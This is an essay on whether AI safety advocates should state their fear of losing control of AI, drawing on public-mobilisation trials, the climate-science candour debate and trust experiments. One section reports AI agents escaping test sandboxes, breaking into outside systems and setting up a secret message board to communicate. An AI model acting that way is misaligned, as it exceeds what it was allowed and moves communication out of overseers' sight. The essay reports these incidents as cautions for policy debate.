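Frank warnings have done worse in tests on the general public. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, reported a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. Environmental damage scored 100 on the index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores appear to be relative to the harm that motivated people most, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The trial also recorded behaviour,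 and more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

Trippenbach and colleagues got a similar result when they tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they report that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to build a mass movement on fear of extinction, which was the least effective theme. They are less useful for defending security framing. Social Change Lab had planned to test AI warfare as well, and if the trial included a military theme, it must have beaten extinction. But the most effective themes were the environment, jobs and children, so an advocate who relied on these results would talk to voters about data centres rather than bioweapons or China.

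Trial participants were also asked for something different from what ControlAI asked of politicians. A legislator can help by signing a statement or tabling an amendment, whereas a member of the public has to believe that joining in will make a difference. Public action is only loosely connected to legislators' support. In ControlAI's own campaign, British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimated that these directly won only 5 to 10 parliamentary supporters.

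Social Change Lab warned in its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment may fail in a real campaign. Real campaigns so far seem to fit the lab's results. PauseAI's largest protest up to then, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But marching takes more effort than signing a petition, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

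People can also become more worried without becoming more active. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject shifted more. But the audience was hardly typical, since its median was already 50% before the event, and the respondents had chosen to attend. They could also agree that AI should be a global priority without having to do anything about it.

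Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a different objection to candour, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They gave more than 10,000 people in Britain and America different accounts of AI and its risks. As Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports, people worried more about present dangers such as job losses, bias and disinformation than about catastrophe. Reading about existential risk made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. An advocate can therefore mention loss of control without expecting listeners to become less concerned about disinformation. However, Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about AI, so their result doesn't show whether listeners would think less of an advocate for mentioning loss of control.

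### When AI agents broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests hosted by outside firms. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after someone set up a test wrongly. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts these three disclosures. In September the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked its Medicare website in June and reached non-public files, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

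No terrorist or foreign government is known to have ordered these attacks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* quotes a Washington Post account in which OpenAI's agents, while looking for answers to a test, set up a secret message board to communicate. A senator who cares only about cybersecurity now has a reason to care whether developers can control their own models. An advocate can give him a security briefing about the danger she fears most, using real examples instead of an imagined terrorist.

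She can still overstate these incidents. The developers could still correct or shut down the models afterwards, so people had not fully lost control. Mistakes in test setup also contributed to some of the incidents. They are good evidence that capable models can do serious damage nobody asked for, but they don't show that a future model will kill everyone. If she says they do, she repeats the mistake of people who in 2023 overstated what bioweapons studies had found.

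The incidents also make it harder to tell how much frank advocates achieved. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence that September, and Sanders's office cited the incidents as the reason. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". SB 1047 had avoided such language two years earlier. Advocates may have made the idea familiar to Congress, but the incidents with OpenAI's agents gave legislators a stronger example than any briefing could.

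ControlAI's first 125 supporters are a cleaner test because they had all signed by May, so OpenAI's disclosure in July can't explain their support. Deepfakes and rising capabilities might still explain part of it.

The British bill came later, on 8 September, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced legislation that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him telling Parliament that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, and that it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Sobel's language was as patriotic as Beall's, invoking sovereignty and national security, but he said plainly that the system would be "under no one's command", whereas Beall had left it unclear whether the danger lay in the system or in whoever owned it.

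### From a hearing to a law

Neither ban looks likely to pass soon. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons notes that these very rarely become law. An earlier amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft and 11 MPs co-sponsored, would have let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The Commons had not considered it by May. ControlAI had mostly briefed backbenchers and peers. By lgonza's count, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

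Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress in mid-September and a president opposed to regulation. Democrats won both houses that November, but they would still lack the 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities to override a veto, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

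The election results are also poor evidence that voters had accepted the argument about loss of control. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined two subjects, and *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* (Tom's Hardware) attributes much of the anger about data centres to electricity bills and noise. This is roughly what one would have expected from Social Change Lab's trial. In December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still thought it unclear what form new AI legislation would take.

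Sanders and Sobel were also asking for far more than most AI bills do, so a stalled ban does not show that frank language failed. California's SB 53, which mainly required companies to disclose information, became law with a clause on models that evade their developers' control. Finding out how candour affects votes would require comparing two bills that asked for the same thing but gave different reasons. An advocate who expects a ban on superintelligence to fail can ask for incident reports instead and still tell the legislator that she wants them because she fears losing control of AI.

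## Norms for scientists and for campaigners: the climate precedent

Climate scientists argued about candour long before AI safety advocates did. Their best-known dispute is over a remark that Stephen Schneider made in 1989 about balancing effectiveness against honesty. Schneider was a climate modeller whose research helped to show that people are changing the climate (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). The dispute matters for AI because many of those who warn about AI are scientists too, and officials may expect more candour from a scientist than from a campaigner.

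### What Schneider said and what his critics quoted

Schneider first described the problem in a journal editorial after the hot, dry American summer of 1988. Television had made the greenhouse effect famous by showing dried-up rivers and burning forests, with very little science. He had warned about warming for years and was partly pleased by the attention. But one hot summer didn't prove that the climate was warming, and he feared that after a cold, wet one the public would lose interest and scientists would lose credibility.

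In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, Schneider (1988) said scientists face a "double ethical bind". The scientific method requires them to include every caveat. But most scientists also want to make the world better, and a 20-second television spot that reaches 50 million people is too short for caveats. He had no formula for balancing the two aims, but he said that scientists who promote their own view of the world must first admit openly what they value.

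He also offered a metaphor short enough to say in 20 seconds. Each summer's weather is like a roll of dice, and greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. One hot summer can't show that the dice have changed, but people who wait for proof will have to live with more warming.

A year later he told Jonathan Schell of Discover magazine much the same. He said scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but also want to prevent a disaster, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and mention few doubts. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between "being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant "being both".

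Critics tended to drop that last sentence. According to ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009), a Detroit News editorial cut parts of the passage. In *Resources and Population*, a March 1996 article for the American Physical Society's newspaper, the economist Julian Simon falsely quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Simon also left out the words "double ethical bind" and the final sentence, and ended his article by calling "professing the truth" humanity's best hope. He did not tell the editor that the wording was false until the issue was in print.

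Schneider replied in the newspaper that he had been complaining about sound bites, which are too short to cover every caveat or every plausible threat. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer articles and books in which people could check what a scientist thought. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences that the possible outcomes and their likelihood are scientific questions, while how to respond is a choice about values.

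The misquotation continued after Schneider's reply. Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) was still supplying the missing sentence nine years later. DeSmog, a website that tracks climate misinformation, reproduces a passage whose writer left out the end of the remark despite citing Schneider's reply as the source.

Schneider's explanation is believable because he had published the editorial before anyone attacked him. But a critic who quoted him in full could still object that he treated honesty as something to weigh against effectiveness. Judith Curry (2011), another climate scientist, argued that the bind arises only when scientists try to influence the public and policy. One answer, in Schneider's editorial, is that scientists who stay out of public debate leave others to describe their work, perhaps badly.

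Schneider was tempted to leave out doubts about the danger he feared, whereas AI safety advocates are tempted to leave out the danger itself by talking only about bioweapons. An advocate who hid what she was trying to prevent would break his 1988 rule about openly admitting one's values. His experience also gives advocates a reason not to discuss the problem in public, because the governance worker's 2023 admission about misleading people is as easy to quote out of context as Schneider's remark was.

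### Advocates and honest brokers

At a Stanford seminar, Schneider asked whether "scientific advocate" was an oxymoron. Stanford News Service's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* quotes him as saying that twenty years earlier the answer would have been a "resounding 'yes'". *Advocacy defending science or destroying it* reports that supporters see advocacy as a scientist's duty in a crisis, while opponents fear that it makes research look biased.

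In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished four roles for scientists, using the example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat in an unfamiliar town. An *issue advocate* recommends one restaurant. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* describes all of them and lets the visitor choose. A *science arbiter* answers the visitor's factual questions. A *pure scientist* provides some research on nutrition and takes no further part.

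Pielke thought democracies needed all four roles. He objected to "stealth issue advocacy", in which someone claims only to be reporting the science while using it to push a policy. The darker of 1a3orn's two explanations was that a funder paid for bioweapons research in order to get open models banned. If that is true, the resulting papers would be an example. But Pielke was worried about people who hide the policy they want. An AI safety advocate who calls for regulation without saying that she fears extinction is open about the policy and hides her main reason for it.

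*The Ethics of Scientific Communication under Uncertainty* (Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, 2014) proposes rules for scientists who write official assessments. It discusses the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, excluding any rapid acceleration of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica, which scientists could not yet model well. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but people who saw only the numbers could have underestimated the danger.

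An advocate who leaves out loss of control because it is too speculative makes a similar choice. She may feel cautious keeping to dangers with better evidence, but her listener can conclude that the worst case is milder than she believes it is.

Keohane and colleagues listed five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about process, and a clear statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They valued some of these only as means to an end and would let scientists trade them off against one another, but they excluded honesty from such trade-offs because they considered it "intrinsic to science".

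Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, gave scientists more freedom over emphasis. In "Framing Science" (2007), he and the journalist Chris Mooney argued that scientists should stress the aspects of a subject that connect with their audience's values. They might, for example, describe climate change to churchgoers as a matter of caring for God's creation. Nisbet set limits in "The Ethics of Framing Science" (2009). He argued that scientists should seek dialogue, stay true to the evidence, and be open about the values behind a policy instead of claiming that it follows from the science alone. He also argued that they should not frame science to attack a social group or help a political party.

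Nisbet's defence covers some security framing. The CNAS paper on misalignment describes the danger of uncontrolled AI in terms a defence official already uses, much as a scientist might describe warming to churchgoers. But an advocate who talks about bioweapons instead of loss of control is describing a different danger, and the official still hasn't heard about loss of control.

### Whether scientists have a duty to be sincere

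The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denied that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. He argued that people who learn from experts whose work they can't check assume that they should believe whatever meets scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists to assert only what meets those standards. Neither assumption is about what a particular scientist privately believes.

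A member of an IPCC panel can properly announce the panel's agreed figure even if she disagrees with it, because her audience wants the panel's finding and not her opinion. If she is privately convinced of something by data that nobody has reviewed, she should keep quiet about it.

John thought openness could backfire because many people misunderstand how science works. In 2009, stolen emails between climate scientists became public, including one about "Mike's Nature trick". Many readers mistook ordinary talk between colleagues for fraud.

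John's argument against honesty is the most provocative. He imagined a shepherd who sees one wolf but shouts that there is a pack, because this will bring the villagers running. The villagers are wrong about the number of wolves but right that the sheep are in danger, and they save the flock. John called this "well-leading", as the opposite of misleading. He still prohibited "wishful speaking", which means presenting poorly established claims for some purpose other than knowledge. *Scientific deceit* (John 2018) used that idea to explain what is deceitful about drug research that companies secretly manage.

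Well-leading reminded Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, of a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. Moore argued that well-leading fails if the audience knows about it, and that it doesn't help experts under suspicion because it assumes the audience already trusts them. Moore also thought that laypeople rarely judge experts on their own, and instead rely on politicians, journalists and campaigners who have looked more closely. During the AIDS crisis, for instance, many people relied on the activist group ACT UP to scrutinise medical researchers.

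Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argued that John's own rule counts against him. John condemned wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as tools, and the shepherd treats the villagers' beliefs the same way. Figdor also pointed out that scientists now compete for belief with many other sources, so they can't take the public's deference for granted and need openness to earn it.

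Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, agreed with John, with conditions. Experts may knowingly simplify or exaggerate if the audience ends up understanding the subject better overall, if honest alternatives wouldn't work, and if someone can hold the experts to account. Scientists who spoke of a "hole" in the ozone layer, which was really a very thin patch, might meet these conditions. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the American health official Anthony Fauci played down masks, partly to save them for health workers. Lepoutre had qualms about this because people who believed Fauci became less able to protect themselves.

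Even John's argument gives little help to an advocate who hides her main fear. His shepherd exaggerates a real danger, so the villagers at least come ready for wolves. An advocate who fears loss of control but talks only of terrorists is more like a shepherd who shouts "thieves" because the villagers hate thieves. They might lock the gate with the wolf inside, just as an official might secure a dangerous model in a friendly government's data centre. She would also fail Lepoutre's conditions, since she could state her main fear in one sentence and nobody monitors what she says in a closed meeting.

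John's point about sincerity is more useful to her. If a think tank sends her to present its report on bioweapons, and the official knows she is speaking for the think tank, she doesn't have to add her own ranking of the risks. She can't rely on John's point if the official asks what worries her personally.

### Why the speaker's role matters

Suppose researchers have run ten studies of whether chatbots help people make weapons, and three found that they do. A lobbyist who wants stricter rules cites those three to a legislator. He expects her to pick her best evidence, so he concludes only that at least three such studies exist. If a scientist writing an official assessment cites only those three, the legislator will assume that they represent the research as a whole. The citations are equally accurate, but they imply different things because he expects different things from a lobbyist and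 a scientist.

*The Ethics of Communicating Scientific Uncertainty* (Austin, Gray and colleagues, 2015) discusses how lawyers, journalists and scientists treat uncertainty differently, partly because their professions have different standards. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that experts owe decision-makers "candid assessments of what they do and do not know", because advice is of little use to someone who can't tell how sound it is.

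When a scientist campaigns while her audience takes her for a neutral expert, they trust her to summarize the evidence fairly, and she doesn't. They may then trust other scientists less too. *Communicating the Value and Values of Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that when communicators break science's norms, audiences may wonder whether the researchers did too.

### One scientist in several roles

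In AI, the same person often does research, advises governments and campaigns. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is a researcher and campaigner who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned as a shared review of the evidence.

| What Bengio does | His role | What his audience can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes research | Scientist | Full results, including those that weaken his case |
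| Chairs the International AI Safety Report | Science arbiter | A fair summary, including views he rejects |
| Signs the statement on extinction | Concerned individual | That he believes it |
| Supports SB 1047 | Issue advocate | The case for the bill, including his real reasons |

The first edition of the full report, published in January 2025, shows how the roles differ. It described experts as divided over loss of control, with some finding it implausible, some thinking it likely, and others thinking it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Bengio had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he was hardly neutral, but as chair he could properly publish the full range of opinion, for the reason John gives. Leaving out the sceptics would have made him a stealth advocate. At a rally, however, he would have hidden his own view if he had said only that experts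 disagree.

Bengio's audiences may not keep these roles apart. When a California Assembly committee quoted the report to defend acting before the evidence is complete, it relied on the report as a neutral review. A sceptic might trust the report less after learning that its chair had backed the state's previous AI bill. But Bengio campaigns openly, so the sceptic can learn this. About 30 countries also nominated members of the report's advisory panel, which makes it harder for one person's fears to determine what the report covers.

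Private advice is harder to classify. If a minister asks Bengio over dinner what she should worry about, she may want the state of the evidence, his own opinion, or the policy he favours. She can't tell which she is getting unless he tells her. Bengio could use Schneider's distinction between what could happen and what to do about it by summarising where experts disagree, saying what he fears most, and then arguing for a policy. If he didn't separate them, she would probably take all of it as science, so he should hold all of it to the scientist's standard.

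### The defence that everyone selects arguments

Advocates sometimes answer that everyone in politics chooses the arguments most likely to persuade. Even scholars do this. Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says his colleagues express many doubts about trade agreements in seminars but hide them from politicians so as never to "provide ammunition to the barbarians".

The defence works fairly well when a speaker leaves out evidence *against* her case. A legislator assumes that a lobbyist for AI safety will make bioweapons sound as alarming as she can, so he discounts what she says. AI companies will also readily tell him about the studies she left out.

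But if she fears something worse, the discount takes him further from what she believes. Suppose she presents bioweapons as a danger of 8 out of 10, and he marks this down to 5 because she is a lobbyist. If she privately rates loss of control at 10, he should have adjusted upwards. The companies are unlikely to correct him, since they gain nothing by telling him their products are more dangerous than she said. According to Mowshowitz, opponents of SB 1047 did bring up its supporters' fear of extinction, but only to attack the bill.

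The legislator consults some people because they aren't lobbyists, such as a scientist on an advisory panel or a technical fellow in his own office. They can't use the defence either, because he has no reason to discount their advice.

Moore's objection to well-leading suggests a test for everyone else, which is whether an advocate could admit how she chose her arguments and still persuade. A farm lobbyist can admit to a legislator that she picked her strongest arguments, because he already assumed it. An AI safety advocate could try admitting that she chose bioweapons because the legislator would find them easier to believe in than a machine nobody can control. If that would ruin the briefing, he had not allowed for her selection, and she can't excuse it as something everyone in politics expects.

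## Whether strategic framing costs trust

An advocate who leads with bioweapons because they are easier to believe in could damage trust in three ways. A legislator may find out that she fears misalignment more and doubt whatever she tells him next, as Soares warned. He may also begin to doubt other people who brief him on bioweapons, including biologists who do fear them most. In the earlier example with 100 speakers of each kind, this happened to specialists who had hidden nothing. Or the advocate may repeat the argument until she believes it more firmly than the evidence allows. She is then hiding nothing, but her advice is less reliable than the legislator thinks.

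Strategic framing could affect the public's trust in scientists, a senator's trust in a particular lobbyist, and the lobbyist's own beliefs, and each effect needs separate evidence. Public trust could hold steady even if the senator stopped taking the lobbyist's calls, and neither fact would show whether the lobbyist had come to believe her own framing.

### Pushing a policy openly

The paltering experiments came closest to measuring how listeners react when they discover they were misled. Students trusted a buyer less after the discovery, but the buyers were strangers negotiating over land. Other researchers have tested whether people trust a scientist less for advocating a policy, which is closer to politics.

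In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. One of the team describes the set-up in The Conversation. The post varied between participants and, according to Eos, reflected one of six levels of advocacy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation, and fell only when he took a position on building new nuclear power plants.

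The team concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), a release from the journal's publisher, quotes Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, who welcomed the findings but said that nobody should take them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) used the same fictional scientist to cover more topics. The researchers gave 2,453 American adults an extract from a newspaper article in which Wilson described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some people read only about the dangers, while others also read a mild proposal, such as signs about hand washing, or a controversial one, such as compulsory flu shots for everyone. Readers rated Wilson's honesty, competence and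 concern for society, and the researchers averaged the ratings to give a score from 1 to 8.

The mild proposals never lowered Wilson's credibility, and those on severe weather and climate change raised it. Among the controversial proposals, calling for compulsory flu shots lowered it by 0.38 points, and calling for limits on coastal building raised it by 0.26. The controversial proposals on marijuana and climate change made no significant difference. Beall, Myers and colleagues published these revised figures in *Correction* (2019) after finding errors in their data. All the previously significant results remained significant.

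Readers also rated Wilson's motives. On all four subjects, they found him less credible if they thought he wanted personal gain and more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public. Readers who thought he wanted to persuade them did not find him less credible on any subject. Beall and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, though, so some readers may have distrusted Wilson first and suspected his motives afterwards.

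If these results hold for AI, an advocate loses little trust by admitting that she is arguing for a policy. That removes one excuse for presenting advocacy as neutral advice. But participants in both experiments could see what Wilson wanted, and none learned later that he had been worrying about something else, so the results don't show how such a discovery would affect trust.

### When the message doesn't fit the role

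An experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney comes closer to testing the effect of a hidden purpose. As Beall and colleagues describe it, participants believed either that most climate scientists aim to inform the public or that they aim to persuade it to act. Participants then read a message that either gave information or urged action.

| | Audience thought scientists aim to inform | Audience thought scientists aim to persuade |
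|---|---|---|
| Message gave information | Higher trust | Lower trust |
| Message urged action | Lower trust | Higher trust |

People trusted a scientist who did what they expected scientists to do. They expect a known campaigner to campaign, so she may not lose trust by doing it. A technical fellow in a senator's office is there to inform, and is more likely to lose trust if the senator concludes that the fellow has been steering him. Pielke similarly criticizes scientists who push a policy while claiming only to report the science.

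The top right cell of the table should worry biosecurity specialists. The scientists in that cell only gave information, yet people's beliefs about scientists in general led them to trust these scientists less. If officials come to think that people who talk about bioweapons are usually trying to steer them towards something else, a virologist who gives a plain factual briefing could lose their trust in the same way.

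However, the experiment was about whether a speaker means to inform or persuade. An advocate who openly argues for a law is honest about trying to persuade, even if she doesn't say which danger she fears most. The results don't show whether a listener would forgive her for hiding that fear.

### What outsiders suspected

By the autumn of 2023, people in Washington had begun to distrust the AI safety movement. Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, started a series about nonprofits linked to AI safety and effective altruism, and about their main funder, Open Philanthropy. Lazzaro (2023) reported the first findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. She wrote that an organisation backed by Silicon Valley billionaires was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", and stressed its ties to leading AI companies, including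 OpenAI and Anthropic.

This suspicion is about money and access. A reader of Lazzaro's summary would worry that AI companies were quietly shaping the rules, and would not guess that some of the people involved feared those companies' products might kill everyone. When an advocate leaves out her main fear, listeners may assume she has another motive, and in Washington the obvious one is commercial.

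Suspicion of this kind can arise even if every briefing is candid. Beall and colleagues cite research by Critchley, who found that the public trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones because people thought privately funded scientists were more interested in personal gain. A fellow whose salary comes from a foundation with ties to the industry might face the same doubt whatever she said about bioweapons. She can reduce it by disclosing who pays her, which is separate from disclosing what she fears.

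A Washington Examiner article on the Horizon Institute described support for chip export controls as an "outgrowth" of effective altruists' belief that AI could have apocalyptic consequences. It added that Horizon's fellows had at times worked on policies that affected the effective altruism movement's goals. A staffer who had read this might hear a Horizon fellow recommend export controls and wonder whether the fellow was worried about China's army or human extinction, even if the fellow had never thought about extinction. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, but the staffer has no easy way to check what a fellow privately believes.

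These articles are good evidence that suspicion exists, but neither measured its effects, such as whether any office stopped listening to a fellow or rejected a proposal. Nor do they show that security framing caused the suspicion, since journalists also write about the influence of rich donors in many fields where nobody is hiding a fear of extinction.

In October 2025 David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended looser chip exports, accused Anthropic of trying to frighten governments into rules that would suit the company. Anthropic rejected the charge. The episode suggests that candour does not reliably protect a speaker from suspicion, because Anthropic's head had written publicly about losing control of AI, and Sacks treated that stated fear as a sales technique.

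The accusation could do damage because people tend to trust a speaker more if they think she is arguing against her own interest, according to work that Beall and colleagues cite. A company that asks for rules on its own products should benefit from this, unless listeners decide that the rules would hurt its competitors more. A campaigner is better placed than Anthropic to be believed when she warns of extinction, provided that listeners know she has nothing to sell.

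### What insiders suspected

In November 2025, people in the movement argued on LessWrong about whether it deserved trust. One had written that they would be proud to belong to it as long as it kept high standards of integrity, whatever the super PACs said. (Super PACs are American political groups that can spend without limit on elections.) A commenter replied that the movement had no particular integrity to be proud of.

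Someone then listed nine groups for comparison, including political parties, religions, university departments and the US military. The commenter guessed that a person was more likely to meet someone actively working to mislead them when dealing with the AI safety community than with almost any of these groups, and that only the companies building AGI and the US military called for more wariness. The commenter blamed competence as well as bad ethics. In the commenter's view, most organisations mislead people lazily, whereas people in AI safety make detailed plans to change what others believe, and many of them think good consequences justify a lot.

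Another participant, with ten years in the community, had never seen such planning. Their organisation explains AI to the public and policymakers. Staff test many explanations on volunteers and reword whatever confuses them, but they also try to state their actual beliefs, including their uncertainties. The participant said they would happily discuss experiments that weaken the organisation's case, but wouldn't start with those if time were short.

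The critic answered that this was roughly the kind of planning they had meant, but that most people leave out the part about stating their real beliefs. So the two disagreed more about how often this happens than about method. The critic's main examples were FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, and Leverage, a research group. The participant objected that two extreme cases could not show that deception was routine, and the critic agreed that they had not shown the cases to be representative. A third person thought the whole ranking was badly wrong.

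The ranking is one commenter's impression, and nobody else could check how the commenter arrived at it. Even so, the suspicion matters because it comes from inside the movement. An official might dismiss Sacks as a political opponent of safety rules, but would find it harder to dismiss someone who shares the movement's fears and still advises people to keep their guard up. The comment about message testing is also useful to advocates. Testing which words people understand is compatible with honesty, and an organisation can describe the practice publicly without embarrassment, which would be harder if it were testing which danger best distracts senators from the one it fears.

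### Public trust in scientists

If tactical advocacy by scientists had badly damaged trust in scientists generally, large surveys should show it. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, asked 71,922 people the same questions between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a 1-to-5 scale, and no country had low trust overall. About 57% thought most scientists were honest, 11% thought they were dishonest, and most of the rest were in the middle.

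Most people didn't want scientists to stay out of politics either. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate particular policies, although right-leaning and conservative people were less keen on scientists taking part. Scientists were rated lowest on openness, with only 42% of respondents thinking that they paid somewhat or very much attention to other people's views.

Cologna and colleagues asked people how much priority scientists should give to four goals. Public health scored highest, at 4.49 out of 5, and developing defence and military technology scored lowest, at 3.10. People who thought science put too much effort into defence also trusted scientists less. A researcher who always talks about AI in terms of weapons and national defence might therefore remind some listeners of something they already dislike about science.

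The survey is only weak support for that conclusion. The question was about what scientists work on, not how they argue, and warning about a weapon is different from building one. People who already distrusted scientists may have been more willing to believe that scientists work for the military. Opinion also varied widely by country, from 1.88 in Uruguay to 4.07 in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A member of a defence committee would probably not share the average view.

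The survey was also too early and too broad to detect any harm from AI advocacy. Cologna and colleagues finished collecting answers before Politico's series began, and they defined scientists as people who study anything from physics to history. The movement could lose the trust of every technology adviser in Congress without changing these averages.

### Believing one's own message

During the LessWrong argument, another commenter thought the critic had paid too little attention to self-deception. This commenter wrote that some people do plan to mislead, but more people notice that a claim is useful and then stop questioning it. They find it easier to convince others once they have convinced themselves. The critic agreed that this happened a lot, but thought it was common everywhere and that deliberate planning set AI safety apart.

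An advocate might start citing a study of chatbots and pathogens because it impresses congressional staff. Each successful meeting gives her a reason to keep citing it and no reason to look for flaws such as its missing control group. Two years later, a larger trial finds no significant benefit to novices from using chatbots. By then she has told so many people the opposite that she looks for flaws in the trial much harder than she ever did in the original study. If a senator asks whether she believes what she is telling him, she will truthfully say yes.

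Something similar happened in the 2023 argument over open models. Several people who worried about AI admitted that they had accepted headline results about bioweapons without checking them. They had mostly trusted colleagues rather than persuaded themselves, but a legislator still hears a sincere warning from several people, none of whom has examined the evidence. Habryka guessed that advocates become hawkish about China after working in Washington, which would be another way for a useful opinion to become a sincere one.

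This is harder to guard against than deliberate deception, because the advocate can be entirely sincere. The participant who defended message testing described one precaution. Almost every day, when they come across an argument against AI, they ask whether the same argument against social media would have persuaded them that it had to be shut down. If not, the argument is probably weaker than it feels. Similarly, an advocate citing a study on bioweapons risk could ask whether she would accept an equally weak study that made chatbots look safe.

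An organisation can make the problem worse by measuring only how persuasive its messages are. If staff see a weekly score for how many volunteers a pathogen story convinced, but none for how well it fits the latest trials, they will learn a lot about what persuades people and gradually forget about the evidence. A written record of each person's private ranking of the risks would at least show whether it had drifted towards the message.

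### What security framing gains in return

An advocate might accept some risk to her credibility if security arguments worked much better than the alternatives. Researchers have tested whether they do for climate change, where campaigners also hoped that security arguments would reach people who didn't care about the environment.

For *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change*, Myers, Nisbet and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,127 Americans in December 2010. Each read a news article that stressed the risks to the environment, public health or national security, and marked the passages that made them hopeful or angry. Big Think's *NPR News on Framing Global Warming as a Public Health Threat* reports that the researchers checked all three articles for accuracy with scientists and other experts.

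The health article generally produced the most hope and the least anger. Among people who already doubted or dismissed climate change, the security article seemed to provoke anger, though Myers and colleagues said only that it might "possibly boomerang". Their caution was justified because they had divided respondents into six groups by attitude and three by article, which left an average of about 60 people in each combination.

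Later work makes the health article's advantage look less secure. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review, cites two studies of the general population in which health framing made people no more hopeful than other messages, including ones about national security, or no message. *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health* reports that health framing no longer worked reliably when Americans also read a message denying climate change. AI safety advocates' arguments to legislators will rarely go unanswered either, since companies with much larger lobbying budgets will visit the same legislators.

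Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, tested security framing more directly. In March 2015 they recruited American adults online for 30 cents each and got 1,053 usable responses. One group read nothing. The others read a paragraph about national security, human rights or the environment, with or without its official source, which for the security paragraph was the Department of Defense. Everyone then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10.

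None of the three approaches changed opinion overall. Some made Republicans and people on the political right rate climate policy as *less* important, and the differences between left and right tended to be largest when readers saw the source. Singh and Swanson had expected people on the right to be harder to persuade, but had not expected them to lower their ratings. Campaigners often choose security language to win over people on the right.

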